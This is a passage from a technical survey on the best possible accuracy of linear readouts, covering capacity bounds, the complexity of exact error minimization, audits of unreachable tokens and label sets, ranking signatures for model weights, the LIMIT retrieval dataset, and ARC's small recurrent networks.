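| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 91.4% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 57.8% | 56.3% |

Up to a load of about 20, the error-ball ceiling is 2 to 4 percentage points above the accuracy the formula gives. But at α = 4, the formula gives more than twice as many errors as the minimum the ceiling allows.

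Stojnic's comparison argument shows that the formula is a ceiling. When a readout may get a fraction ε of the P labels wrong, the argument removes the εP largest shortfalls. If the vector of remaining shortfalls is still longer than √d, no readout can make so few errors. This threshold is exactly the Gardner–Derrida equation. For random points, therefore, no readout is more accurate than the values in the third column, apart from fluctuations that vanish as d grows. The second half of the proof, which shows that a suitable readout exists, does not apply here. It requires a convex set of acceptable outcomes, and the set is no longer convex when the readout may choose which labels to get wrong.

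If the readout must also achieve a margin κ, the integral is of (κ − t)² from z to κ, and Φ(z) is the share of states that fall short of that margin. With κ = 0.5, at least 10.5% of states fall short at α = 2, where a readout without a margin can still fit nearly all labelings perfectly. At α = 4, requiring this margin raises the share of failures from 6.2% to 21.4%.

### Why the counting ceiling is loose

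The bound is loose because neighboring error balls overlap, so some labelings are counted more than once. In the earlier example with 20 hidden states and two weights, the sizes of the 40 balls add up to 8,440, but the balls contain only 6,080 distinct labelings. The true share of labelings that a readout can fit with at most two errors is therefore 0.58%, compared with the bound of 0.80%.

In high dimensions the overlap is far greater. By the comparison argument, nearly all labelings at α = 4 need at least 6.2% errors, so they have no cells within 5% errors. Yet the average number of such cells for a random labeling grows like 2^(0.098P), because H(0.05) + H(1/4) is 1.098. This average makes a 5% error rate look easy to reach, but only because a small minority of labelings have enormous numbers of them. A labeling close to one cell is usually close to many of its neighbors. Gardner met the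 same difficulty with the average size of a cell.

### What replica symmetry breaking corrects

The Gardner–Derrida formula relies on replica symmetry, the assumption that any two of the best readouts have the same overlap, as if they all lay in one region of weight space. This assumption is correct up to the capacity but fails beyond it, where different readouts can get different sets of labels wrong and still make almost the same number of errors. The best readouts therefore form many separate groups.

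Calculations with replica symmetry breaking allow for this by dividing readouts into groups. The one-step version uses two overlaps, one for readouts in the same group and one for readouts in different groups. Further steps put groups inside larger groups, and the full theory uses a continuous range of overlaps. The one-step calculation never predicts fewer errors than the simple formula, because it maximizes the number of errors over a wider family of solutions that includes the symmetric one.

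At moderate loads the correction is small, so the simple formula gives a fair estimate of accuracy. Gerl and Krey compare it with a one-step calculation by Majer and colleagues and find little difference in the error rates. Györgyi, in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, uses the full theory and also finds that the number of errors per state changes only slightly. However, the distributions of overlaps and margins change considerably, so the formula describes the readouts that achieve this accuracy poorly.

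Gerl and Krey also tried a simpler correction of their own. Without a margin, it predicts an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/α, which is the minimum accuracy from fitting some labels and guessing the rest. At α = 10 this is 60%, below the 62.4% that Hebb's rule reaches. In simulations, they trained readouts for the largest margin, removed the hardest state and trained again. The increase in margin agreed with the replica calculations rather than their own, as they acknowledge.

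From a load of about 95, the simple formula predicts an accuracy above the error-ball ceiling, which is impossible. At a load of α = 1,000, it predicts 57.8%, but the ceiling is 56.3%. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019) explain the failure in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*. They prove that at high loads the best accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to 1/√α, using Hebb's rule for the lower bound and a standard theorem of learning theory for the upper bound. In the replica-symmetric formula, the excess shrinks only like 1/α^(1/3). One step of symmetry breaking restores the correct rate, and a second step makes no visible difference on their plot.

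The error-ball ceiling also has slightly the wrong rate. Its excess over 50% is approximately √((ln α + 1)/(2α)) at high loads, which is too large by a factor that grows like √(ln α). The true excess shrinks like 1/√α, but Abbara and colleagues leave the exact constant open. The capacity, the effect of a margin on it, the ceiling from the comparison argument and the rate at high loads have all been proved. The exact minimum number of errors beyond capacity, which Maillard and colleagues listed as an open problem, is still unknown.

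All these figures describe random points with random labels. Real hidden states often cluster by class, so one has to calculate their optimum directly.

### Testing for a perfect readout

Whether a perfect readout exists is easy to determine, even with thousands of activations. Write each label yᵢ as +1 or −1. A linear program looks for weights w and a bias b such that

yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every hidden state hᵢ.

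Any strict separation can be scaled up to satisfy these inequalities, so the program has a solution exactly when the classes are separable. If they are not, the same calculation proves it by producing a point that is a weighted average of the "plus" states and also of the "minus" states.

For example, the toy network has hidden states A = (1, 4) and C = (4, 1), both "plus", and B = (1, 2), "minus". If we add D = (2, 2), "minus", and E = (5, 3), "plus", a readout with a bias can get all five right using the rule "plus if h₁ + h₂ − 4.5 is positive". If we also add F = (3, 3), "minus", no readout can get all six right. Since F = (4A + 3E + 2C)/9, any readout that outputs "plus" at A, C and E also outputs "plus" at F. The linear program does not show the minimum number of errors, however.

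### Finding the best imperfect readout

All the weights in one cell of weight space make the same errors, so it is enough to examine one point in each cell.

Without a bias, each of the five states A to E corresponds to a line through the origin in the plane of weights, and the five lines cut the plane into ten wedges. The weights (1, 0) label every state "plus". As the weights rotate clockwise from there, they cross the lines of A, B, D, E and C in that order, and each crossing changes that state's label.

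| Weights | States labeled "minus" | States labeled wrongly | Errors | Errors with opposite weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | none | B, D | 2 | 3 |
| (3, −1) | A | A, B, D | 3 | 2 |
| (4, −3) | A, B | A, D | 2 | 3 |
| (2, −3) | A, B, D | A | 1 | 4 |
| (1, −3) | A, B, D, E | A, E | 2 | 3 |

Reversing the weights reverses every label, so five rows cover all ten wedges. The best readout makes one error and is 80% accurate. Since only one label changes at each step, most of the computation is sorting the states by angle, which takes on the order of P log P operations.

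With a bias there are three weights, and the six states A to F give six planes and 32 cells. These cells do not form a single circuit that we could follow, but we can still narrow the search. We can slide the boundary line of a best readout, without turning it, until it touches a hidden state, and then rotate it around that state until it touches another. No state crosses the line during these moves, so at least one best readout has a boundary that passes arbitrarily close to two of the states. This leaves only 15 pairs of states to try.

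For each pair, we draw the line through both states and count the errors among the other four, once for each choice of "plus" side. The two states on the line do not count as errors, because a slight shift or tilt can put each on its correct side. For example, the line through A and C is h₁ + h₂ = 5. With "plus" above it, E, B and D are classified correctly and F is not. A slight downward shift puts A and C on the "plus" side, so F is the only error. The linear program has ruled out zero errors, so the best accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

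He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, prove that this shortcut works for any number of activations d. They use a version of duality that turns each state into a hyperplane and each boundary into a point, so that a state lies above a boundary exactly when the boundary's point lies above the state's hyperplane. This removes one dimension but doesn't record which side of a boundary is "plus", so each cell represents both a labeling and its opposite. The total number of labelings equals the number of cells plus the number of bounded cells. Four states in the plane give 11 cells, 3 of them bounded, which makes 14 labelings, as Cover's formula predicts.

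A boundary through d of the states corresponds to a point where d hyperplanes cross and 2^d cells meet. Together, these cells cover every way of labeling those d states, so one of them labels all d correctly. It is therefore enough to count the errors on the other P − d states at each of the C(P, d) crossing points. Ties between points need separate treatment if the states are not in general position.

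### The cost of exact search

Checking every candidate against all P states, each with d activations, takes on the order of P^(d+1) steps. He and Little estimate a worst-case time of 1.2 seconds for 150 states with three activations, compared with about 317 years for an earlier branch-and-bound method. On small real datasets, their search found the best possible training accuracy, and on most of them it also had higher test accuracy than standard approximate methods. The best known algorithms avoid recounting all the errors for each candidate and take on the order of P^d steps. But 1,000 states with ten activations produce about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates.

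The search takes fewer steps when the best readout makes few errors. *Robust Classification of Dynamic Bichromatic point Sets in R2* (2024) describes an earlier exact method that takes on the order of P·k^(d+1)·log P steps, where k is the number of errors the best readout makes. Accepting an accuracy within ε of the best also shortens the search, because a random sample is then enough, and its size depends on d and ε but not on P. Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, cite a method that passes through the data once and then takes on the order of 1/ε^d steps, up to logarithmic factors.

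When d can grow with the data, minimizing the errors is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time. Approximating the best accuracy is also hard. Munteanu and colleagues cite a theorem of Guruswami and Raghavendra that it is NP-hard even to distinguish datasets on which some readout is nearly 100% accurate from datasets on which none is much more than 50% accurate. For a probe with thousands of activations, the accuracy reached by training is therefore a lower bound on the best accuracy, and there is usually no practical way to find out how much higher the best is.

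### Which running-time limits still hold

Several arguments that exact search must be slow for a fixed d relied on hypotheses that are now known to be false. One was the 3SUM hypothesis, that finding three numbers that add up to zero among n numbers takes essentially n² steps. Another was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network takes essentially n³ steps. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered. The exponents fall only to 1.9992 and 2.9995, but any constant reduction in the exponent is enough to refute the hypotheses.

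For two activations and a bias, earlier work used the shortest-path hypothesis to derive a limit of P^(3/2) steps for exact search, and 3SUM to derive a limit of 1/ε² for approximate search. Neither derivation is now evidence that the search is hard. Munteanu and colleagues extended the 3SUM argument to d activations by using k-SUM, the same problem with k = d + 1 numbers, and obtained a limit of about P^((d+1)/2), with the exponent rounded up. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then refuted the k-SUM hypothesis for every odd k, so the limit loses its support when d is even. When d is odd, as with three activations and 4-SUM, the hypothesis still stands.

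Munteanu and colleagues also prove a stronger lower bound on running time that does not use k-SUM and matches the P^d running time of the best algorithms. It assumes the affine degeneracy conjecture, which says that checking whether any d + 1 of n points lie on one hyperplane takes essentially n^d steps. Their reduction replaces each point with two points a tiny distance apart, one labeled "plus" and the other "minus". A readout gets both right if its boundary passes between them, and exactly one right otherwise. A boundary can separate at least d + 1 pairs if some d + 1 of the original points lie on one hyperplane, and at most d pairs if none do. Computing the fewest possible errors therefore also determines whether any d + 1 of the original points lie on one hyperplane.

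The conjecture has not been refuted, but the case for it in the plane has weakened. There, the problem is to find three points on one line, and the 3SUM hypothesis used to imply that this takes quadratic time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams now list this as an open question. One version of the limit needs no conjecture. An algorithm that gets information about the points only by testing which side of a hyperplane they lie on needs on the order of P^d tests.

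*Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) offers a replacement for some of the planar limits. It assumes that, for some fixed k of at least 4, detecting k equally spaced numbers in a subset of 1, …, N takes essentially N² steps. From this, Fischer derives a quadratic lower bound on the time needed to find a point that lies in as many of n half-planes as possible. This is the dual form of the planar search: once we fix which side of the boundary is "plus", each labeled hidden state becomes a half-plane of boundaries that classify it correctly, and the point in the most half-planes is the best readout.

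### Conditions for a tight ceiling

The ceilings derived so far are tight under different conditions:

- Cover's formula gives the exact number of separable labelings when the hidden states are in general position.
- The error-ball ceiling would require balls that do not overlap. For random points it matches the best accuracy up to a load of 2, where both are 100%, and is loose at moderate loads above that.
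- The exact-match ceiling requires the readout's hyperplanes to form the maximum number of cells, the network to reach all of them, and the cells to correspond to the most frequent correct outputs.
- The ceiling for on/off units requires a readout that can give every activation pattern its majority label at the same time.
- The ceiling for alternating labels on a line requires the readout's sum to cross zero on every straight piece, which one hidden layer can achieve with three or more ReLU units and enough points.
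- Fano's ceiling requires the readout to choose the most likely class at every hidden state, with the same probability of error everywhere and all wrong classes equally likely.
- For a trained readout to attain any of these ceilings, training must find the right weights, and the margins must be large enough to withstand rounding errors and noise.

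## Audits of real output layers and embedding models

A linear program can determine whether a trained output layer can produce a given output, even when the layer's best possible accuracy is too hard to compute. Researchers have used this test to look for outputs that can never be produced in language models, translation models and multi-label classifiers. For search systems, they have instead measured accuracy on a task that requires retrieving many different combinations of documents.

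### Tokens that can never come first

In 2022, Grivas and colleagues checked 150 public models for tokens that cannot be the top prediction for any hidden state. They ran their quick search for up to 2,500 steps per token and passed any undecided tokens to the linear program. The audit took three days on a 12-core processor. An earlier method by Demeter and colleagues ignored bias terms and detected only 68% of the cases that an exact algorithm found.

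In the seven language models, which included BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, every token could be the top prediction. The search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never be the top prediction. All 13 belonged to a family of 32 Helsinki-NLP models, which have biases and 512 activations.

These 13 models had more than 400 different unreachable tokens between them, of which 307 were single characters and most of the rest were meaningless strings. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and the Russian stem of "preliminary". Both are rare because the tokenizer usually splits these words differently. Tokens this rare hardly lower the accuracy ceiling, which must be very close to 100% even in these models.

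For the Helsinki models, the audit covered only tokens in the target language's script and left out those with digits or punctuation. It also assumed that a model always outputs its top token, but translation systems more often use beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and can include tokens that never rank first. Even if some hidden state ranks a token first, the network may never produce that state.

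Trained output layers can have unreachable classes at much larger widths than random ones. A random layer with 10,000 classes should have none beyond about 30 activations, yet the Helsinki models had some with 512. Chance in training also matters, since three Chinese–English models that differed only in their random seed left 8, 3 and 366 tokens for the linear program to check.

Newer models have larger hidden states. Olmo 3 8B, an open language model from 2025, has 4,096 activations and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. In the earlier estimate for random rows, the largest competing logit falls from 0.21 to about 0.075, compared with 1 for the token itself. Unreachable tokens are therefore unlikely, but only a test of the trained weights could rule them out.

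### Label sets that a classifier cannot produce

Classifiers that assign many labels at once can have far more unreachable outputs. Grivas and colleagues trained such classifiers on three datasets: hospital notes with 8,921 possible codes (MIMIC-III), biomedical abstracts with 20,000 subject headings (BioASQ) and photographs with 8,933 labels (OpenImages). They varied the number of activations fed to the output layer and checked whether the trained layer could produce the correct label set for each test example. The table shows the share of test examples for which it could, taking the median of three training runs.

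| Activations | MIMIC-III | BioASQ | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.8% | 8.8% | 27.6% |
| 50 | 44.9% | 65.0% | 84.4% |
| 100 | 93.1% | 99.5% | 99.97% |
| 200 | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is also an upper bound on that layer's exact-match accuracy on the test set. With 200 activations, the layer missed only one of the 3,371 label sets in MIMIC-III.

A layer with 25 activations and 8,921 labels has about 2 × 10⁷¹ cells, far more than the 3,371 sets it would have to produce, so the number of cells does not explain the low figures. Most of those cells correspond to label sets that never occur. Even small sets can be impossible to produce. One trained layer with 50 activations could not produce the correct set for a hospital note with seven codes, although a layer of sines and cosines needs only 15 activations to produce every set of seven.

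The redesigned layer adds trained columns to fixed columns of sines and cosines. There are 161 fixed columns for MIMIC-III and 101 for each of the other datasets, where k is 50. The linear program confirmed that the layer could produce all the test sets, except for about five of the 10,000 in BioASQ when there were only 25 trained columns. The solver had numerical difficulties on most of these. Many cells were also small. In the same setting, only 8,174 of the 10,000 contained a ball of radius 1, even though the test allows very large activations.

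With the same number of trained columns, the redesigned layer has more activations than the plain one. The redesigned layer for MIMIC-III has 186 activations with 25 trained columns, and a plain layer with 200 activations does almost as well. On BioASQ, a redesigned layer with 201 activations, 100 of them trained columns, had a higher F1@10 score than a plain layer with 200, using about half as many trainable weights. F1@10 combines precision and recall for the ten highest-scoring labels. Reachability cannot explain this gain, because the plain layer could already produce every label set in the test data. The redesigned layer also guarantees that the label sets of later examples will be reachable, as long as they stay within the size limit.

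### Token rankings as signatures

An output layer can produce only a tiny share of the possible rankings of its vocabulary. By the earlier counts, Olmo 3 8B can produce fewer than 10^41,000 out of about 10^458,334. Finlayson and colleagues use this limit to test whether a set of weights belongs to a particular model.

Suppose a company's online service returns token rankings from a private model, and someone publishes weights supposedly leaked from that model. For each of a few rankings from the service, a linear program can check whether some hidden state would make the published output layer produce the same ranking. If any ranking has no such hidden state, the weights are not from the private model. If every ranking has one, the output layer is almost certainly genuine.

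Finlayson and colleagues tried this with 100 rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open language model with 50,304 tokens and 512 activations. Only the model's own output layer could produce the full rankings. After they trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.00012, the new output layer could not produce any of them.

Partial rankings also distinguish models. For each ranking, k is the smallest number of top tokens that another output layer cannot put first in the same order. For a Pythia 70M model trained on similar data, half of the rankings were impossible by k = 370. For a random layer, k was below 100. It exceeded 512, the number of activations, only for the layer from one training step later.

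They also tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B on the output layer of Olmo 3 8B Instruct, a further-trained version of the model. The ranking became impossible at k = 2,481, where each linear program took two to three minutes. One ranking and one pair of models are too few to show how the method performs on large models in general.

To forge the signature, an attacker would need to build an output layer that can produce the same rankings. Finlayson and colleagues prove that building one is at least as hard as any problem in NP. In a trial with 128 tokens and 64 activations, gradient descent usually failed to fit more than 50 rankings. When it did fit 48, the new layer could not produce any of 2,000 other rankings from the original layer. The proof covers only the worst case, so a method that works on typical models may still exist.

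The signature identifies only the output layer, since changes to earlier layers do not affect which rankings the output layer can produce. Publishing full rankings is risky because, with enough of them, Finlayson and colleagues could approximately reconstruct the output layer, though not accurately enough to forge its signature. They suggest that services return only the top d tokens, which is enough to tell most models apart.

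### The LIMIT dataset

Many search systems turn queries and documents into vectors, called embeddings, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's vector. This is a linear readout in which the query's vector is the hidden state and each document's vector is a row of weights. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue that the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents such a system can return. They built a dataset called LIMIT to test this.

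LIMIT contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing and has exactly two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of these. A smaller version contains only these 46 documents.

The table gives recall@2 for the small version and recall@100 for the full one. Recall@k is the share of correct documents that appear among the k highest-scoring documents.

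| System | Dimensions | 46 documents, recall@2 | 50,000 documents, recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5% | 8.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors per text | 83.5% | 54.8% |
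| BM25 | one per word | 97.8% | 93.6% |

The first six systems use a single vector per text, and all did badly on a task that looks easy. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read the 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together and answered every query correctly. BM25, an older method that matches words, also did well, but it depended on the queries and documents using the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below those of most of the embedding models.

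Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without text, to study dimension without the difficulties of language. They gave each document its own unit vector, along with one query vector, also of unit length, for each possible pair of documents, and adjusted all the vectors directly by gradient descent. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until gradient descent could no longer get every pair right.

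| Dimensions | Documents at the limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fitted to the results predicts a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These predictions are long extrapolations, since the largest experiment had 45 dimensions. But if the curve is even roughly right, the embedding models in the table have many more dimensions than LIMIT requires.

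### Does the number of dimensions explain the failures?

A result from Zucchet and colleagues gives a stronger reason to doubt that dimension explains the scores. They proved that 2k activations are enough to single out every set of k items, however many items there are, so four dimensions are enough for every pair in LIMIT. Solutions therefore exist in four dimensions for any number of documents, but gradient descent failed to find one at around ten documents.

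But the cells in these solutions can be extremely thin. When the sine and cosine construction is scaled to vectors of length 1, some pairs among 46 documents score only 0.00003 higher than the next document. With 50,000 documents, the smallest gap is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to resolve in double precision.

In the first version of their paper, Weller and colleagues derived their limit from sign rank, the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have a given pattern of signs. In the current version, they keep the proof in an appendix but note that the sign rank is at most 2k regardless of the number of documents, and that the solutions would generally need infinite precision. The main text now has a theorem that requires a margin.

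The theorem concerns documents and queries with vectors of length 1. For every set of k documents, there must be a query that scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. With n documents and d dimensions, this is possible only if

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

The proof uses the queries for two different sets, one document that is only in the first set, and one that is only in the second. The first query scores the first document at least 2γ higher than the second document, and the second query scores the second document at least 2γ higher than the first. The difference between the queries therefore has a dot product of at least 4γ with the difference between the documents, which has length at most 2, so the queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all C(n, k) queries then don't overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing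 volumes gives the inequality.

Weller and colleagues treat γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 between scores, as typical of real models. At that value, the theorem requires at least 9 dimensions for all pairs of 50,000 documents and at least 3 for all pairs of 46. The models in the table have at least 1,024 dimensions, so the new theorem does not explain their scores either.

The theorem gives only a minimum dimension, but 512 dimensions are enough for LIMIT, even with random document vectors. Suppose 50,000 documents have random vectors of length 1, and each query points midway between its two correct documents. Standard estimates for random vectors show that, for every pair, both correct documents score at least about 0.6 and no other document scores more than about 0.35, so the gap is larger than 0.2.

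The failures must then come mainly from how the encoders turn text into vectors. Weller and colleagues support this with another experiment, in which they trained an embedding model on queries about other likes and dislikes. With 1,024 dimensions, it reached a recall@2 of only 1.0% on LIMIT. When they trained it on the test queries instead, it reached 85.5% with just 32 dimensions. So 32 dimensions were enough to represent most of the answers, but what the model learned from other queries did not carry over to the test queries. Weller and colleagues also suggest that the models have weaknesses beyond their dimension, since 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents in the experiment without text.

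They also found that scores rise with the number of dimensions. When they shortened Promptriever's vectors to 32 numbers, its recall@2 on the small version fell from 54.3% to 6.1%. But Promptriever was not designed to have its vectors shortened, so shortening them also discards information, and the drop can't be attributed to dimension alone. Across models, the relationship is weak. For example, Qwen3 has four times as many dimensions as Snowflake Arctic and scores about the same on the small version.

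### Where dimension does set a limit

Dimension matters more when a system must return large sets. However, no number of dimensions is enough to retrieve every set of 1,000 documents out of 10 million with a score gap of 0.2, a task for which Weller and colleagues calculate a minimum of 4,257 dimensions. Such a gap would require the average vector of every set to be at least 0.2 away from the average of the other documents. If we choose k documents at random from a much larger collection, the typical distance is at most about 1/√k, so a gap of 0.2 for every set is impossible once k exceeds about 25.

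Even without a margin, an embedding model needs 2,000 dimensions to be able to return every possible set of 1,000 documents, while web-scale search usually uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on which sets people ask for. The QUEST dataset has 325,000 documents and 3,357 queries, each with about 20 correct answers. There are about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents, so a system could answer every QUEST query correctly and still be unable to return most of these sets.

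Complete rankings require even more dimensions. Rozonoyer, You and colleagues (2026) prove in *Autoregressive Ranking* that a system that ranks k documents by distance needs at least ln(k!)/(2 ln k) dimensions to produce every order. For 1,000 documents, this minimum is 428. Counting the rankings exactly raises it to 999, one fewer than the number of documents.

A language model can avoid this limit by writing each document's name token by token. Rozonoyer and colleagues prove that, with suitable names and an ideal network below the output layer, a fixed number of activations is enough to rank any number of documents. At each step, the output layer only has to choose among a small set of tokens. In one experiment, the names used almost the whole vocabulary, so the output layer could not produce every ranking of the tokens. They explain that the model could still do well because most possible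 sequences never came up.

The dimension of the hidden state hardly limits the prediction of single next tokens. Two activations are enough in principle to rank any token first, and *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that they can also give the most likely token the right probability to any desired precision. Basri and Jacobs's result on the top probabilities is consistent with this. *Lost in Backpropagation* attributes the harm from a narrow output layer to training, where the layer restricts the gradients that reach the rest of the network.

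## Experiments on small trained networks

Small networks trained on artificial tasks make it easier to tell whether errors come from an upper bound on accuracy or from training, which is hard to do for a large language model or a search system. The correct answer is known for every input, and a researcher can sometimes build better weights by hand, which proves that training fell short of what the architecture allows.

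### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, released a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The networks that ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses in most detail read n numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. For the numbers 3, 9 and 5, the correct output is position 3.

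These are recurrent networks, which means that they apply the same weights at every step. The hidden state h starts at zero, and each new number x changes it to

ReLU(Wh + ux),

where W is a d × d matrix and u is a vector of d input weights. After the last number, a linear readout with one row per position computes n logits, and the position with the largest logit is the network's answer. There are no biases, so the network has d² + d + nd weights in total. ARC measured accuracy on independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

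| Numbers | Hidden units | Weights | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units |

After the first number, the two units of the hand-built network for two numbers hold max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁). After the second, they hold max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), so only one of them is on. If the first unit is on, x₂ is larger, and the readout outputs position 1. With the numbers 3 and 5, for example, the hidden state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0), and the logits are 2 and −2.

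### A proof of accuracy, piece by piece

The trained network for two numbers works in nearly the same way, but its weights are slightly off. ARC calculated its error rate from the weights alone. They first rescaled the hidden units so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which does not change the network's answers. Because the network has no biases, rays from the origin divide the plane into six pieces, and the difference between the two logits is a linear function of x₁ and x₂ on each piece.

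In four of the pieces, only one hidden unit is on at the end. Each of these pieces lies on one side of the line x₁ = x₂, and the network's answer is correct throughout. The line passes through the other two pieces, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. In these two pieces, the difference between the logits is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, and the network switches its answer where this is zero. A perfect network would have a₁ = a₂, and in the trained network they agree to within about one part in 2,048.

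The network's boundary is therefore tilted away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two pieces, or 1/2,048 in total. Two independent normal numbers are equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, so the error rate is this angle divided by the full circle:

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

ARC measured an error rate very close to this. Estimating the rate by testing would take tens of thousands of random inputs, while the proof takes only a few operations.

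### Why the proof does not extend to larger networks

Every additional number adds a step, which acts like another layer, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. For ten numbers and 16 hidden units, the product bound on pieces allows up to 2 × 17⁹, or about 2.4 × 10¹¹, along a single line through the input space. (The first step contributes only a factor of 2, because all the units switch at x₁ = 0.)

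Checking so many pieces would take too long, and ARC also argues that the result would not be a good explanation. ARC measures an explanation in bits, based on how surprising each fact it has to check is. The sign of a weight counts as one bit, and an agreement to one part in 2,048 counts as 11. The proof for the smallest network totals about 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation complete only if its total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the weights. That number cannot exceed the size of the weights, which is 13,824 bits for 432 weights of 32 bits. Checking each piece separately could require far more bits than that.

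For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar pieces together. Estimating accuracy this way was about as efficient as testing random inputs.

Some hidden units in the network with 432 weights have a recognizable role. One unit holds the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if none was positive), and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised this maximum. At the next step, the first unit adds the two together to update the maximum. Three more units build on these two. One computes the maximum so far minus the latest number, and the other two compute the same difference with one particular earlier number left out of the maximum. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest value. ARC's hand-built network uses 22 hidden units to compute all ten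 of these leave-one-out maximums.

Most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, so it has not calculated the network's accuracy. ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate that accuracy from the weights as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

### Does the number of hidden units limit accuracy?

A network with a single hidden unit can locate the second-largest of n numbers with at most 1/n accuracy, or 10% for ten numbers, if ties count as errors. Its final hidden state is one number, h, which is never negative, and the logit of each position is h times a fixed weight. When h is positive, the position with the largest weight has the highest logit, whatever the input. When h is zero, all the logits are tied at zero. The network can therefore pick only one position, and the second-largest number is equally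 likely to be in any of them.

This ceiling is not tight, at least for two numbers, where a single unit can reach at most 37.5% accuracy and the ceiling is 50%. The unit can reach 37.5%, for example, by outputting max(0, x₂), with a readout that favors position 1. The answer is then right when x₂ is positive and larger than x₁, which happens 3/8 of the time. Position 1 is also the correct answer when both numbers are negative and x₂ is larger, but in that case the unit outputs 0.

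If the program resolves ties in favor of the first position, an inactive unit also produces an answer. The program can then output either of two positions, which doubles the accuracy ceiling to 2/n. For two numbers, a single unit with an input weight of −1, a recurrent weight of −1 and a readout that favors position 2 reaches 87.5% accuracy. It fails only when both numbers are positive and the first is larger.

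With two hidden units, counting the possible outputs no longer gives an upper bound on accuracy, because a linear readout can give every position a wedge of the activation plane where its score is highest, even when neither activation can be negative. With 16 units, a readout could produce every ranking of the ten positions, while the task needs only ten different outputs.

The number of linear pieces does not set a limit either. Along a line through the input space, any two of the ten numbers tie at most once (unless they are equal along the whole line), so the position of the second-largest number changes at most 45 times. The network can have billions of times as many pieces.

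If there is a limit below 100%, it must come from the recurrent layer, which has to update the same 16 activations with the same weights at every step. One informal test points to this layer as the source of the errors. A researcher found that the 432-weight network reached 100% accuracy when all inputs except the two largest were set to zero. The readout can therefore identify every position, and the network makes errors when the other eight numbers disturb the hidden state.

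There appears to be no published upper bound on accuracy for a given number of hidden units on this task. The 95.3% may therefore be the limit for 16 units, or training may have failed to find a better solution. For the smallest network, training missed a perfect solution that exists at the same size, and the improved network for three numbers suggests that training lost accuracy there too. The hand-built network for ten numbers has six more hidden units than the trained one, so it does not show whether 16 units could do better. Training also minimized cross-entropy, a smooth measure of error, rather than the number of wrong answers, although the two are closely related.

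### Memorizing random facts

The position of the second-largest number follows a simple rule, so counts of random labelings are not very relevant to it. These counts are more relevant when a network must memorize labels that follow no rule. In July 2026, two interpretability researchers challenged others to write down the weights of such a network without gradient descent. They reasoned that anyone who understands how a trained network stores facts should be able to build one that stores as many facts.

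Each fact in the challenge is a pair of tokens with a random label. Each token has one weight vector for the first position and another for the second. The network adds the vectors for the two tokens in their positions, applies a ReLU to each entry, and passes the resulting hidden state to a linear readout without biases. The predicted label is the one with the largest logit.

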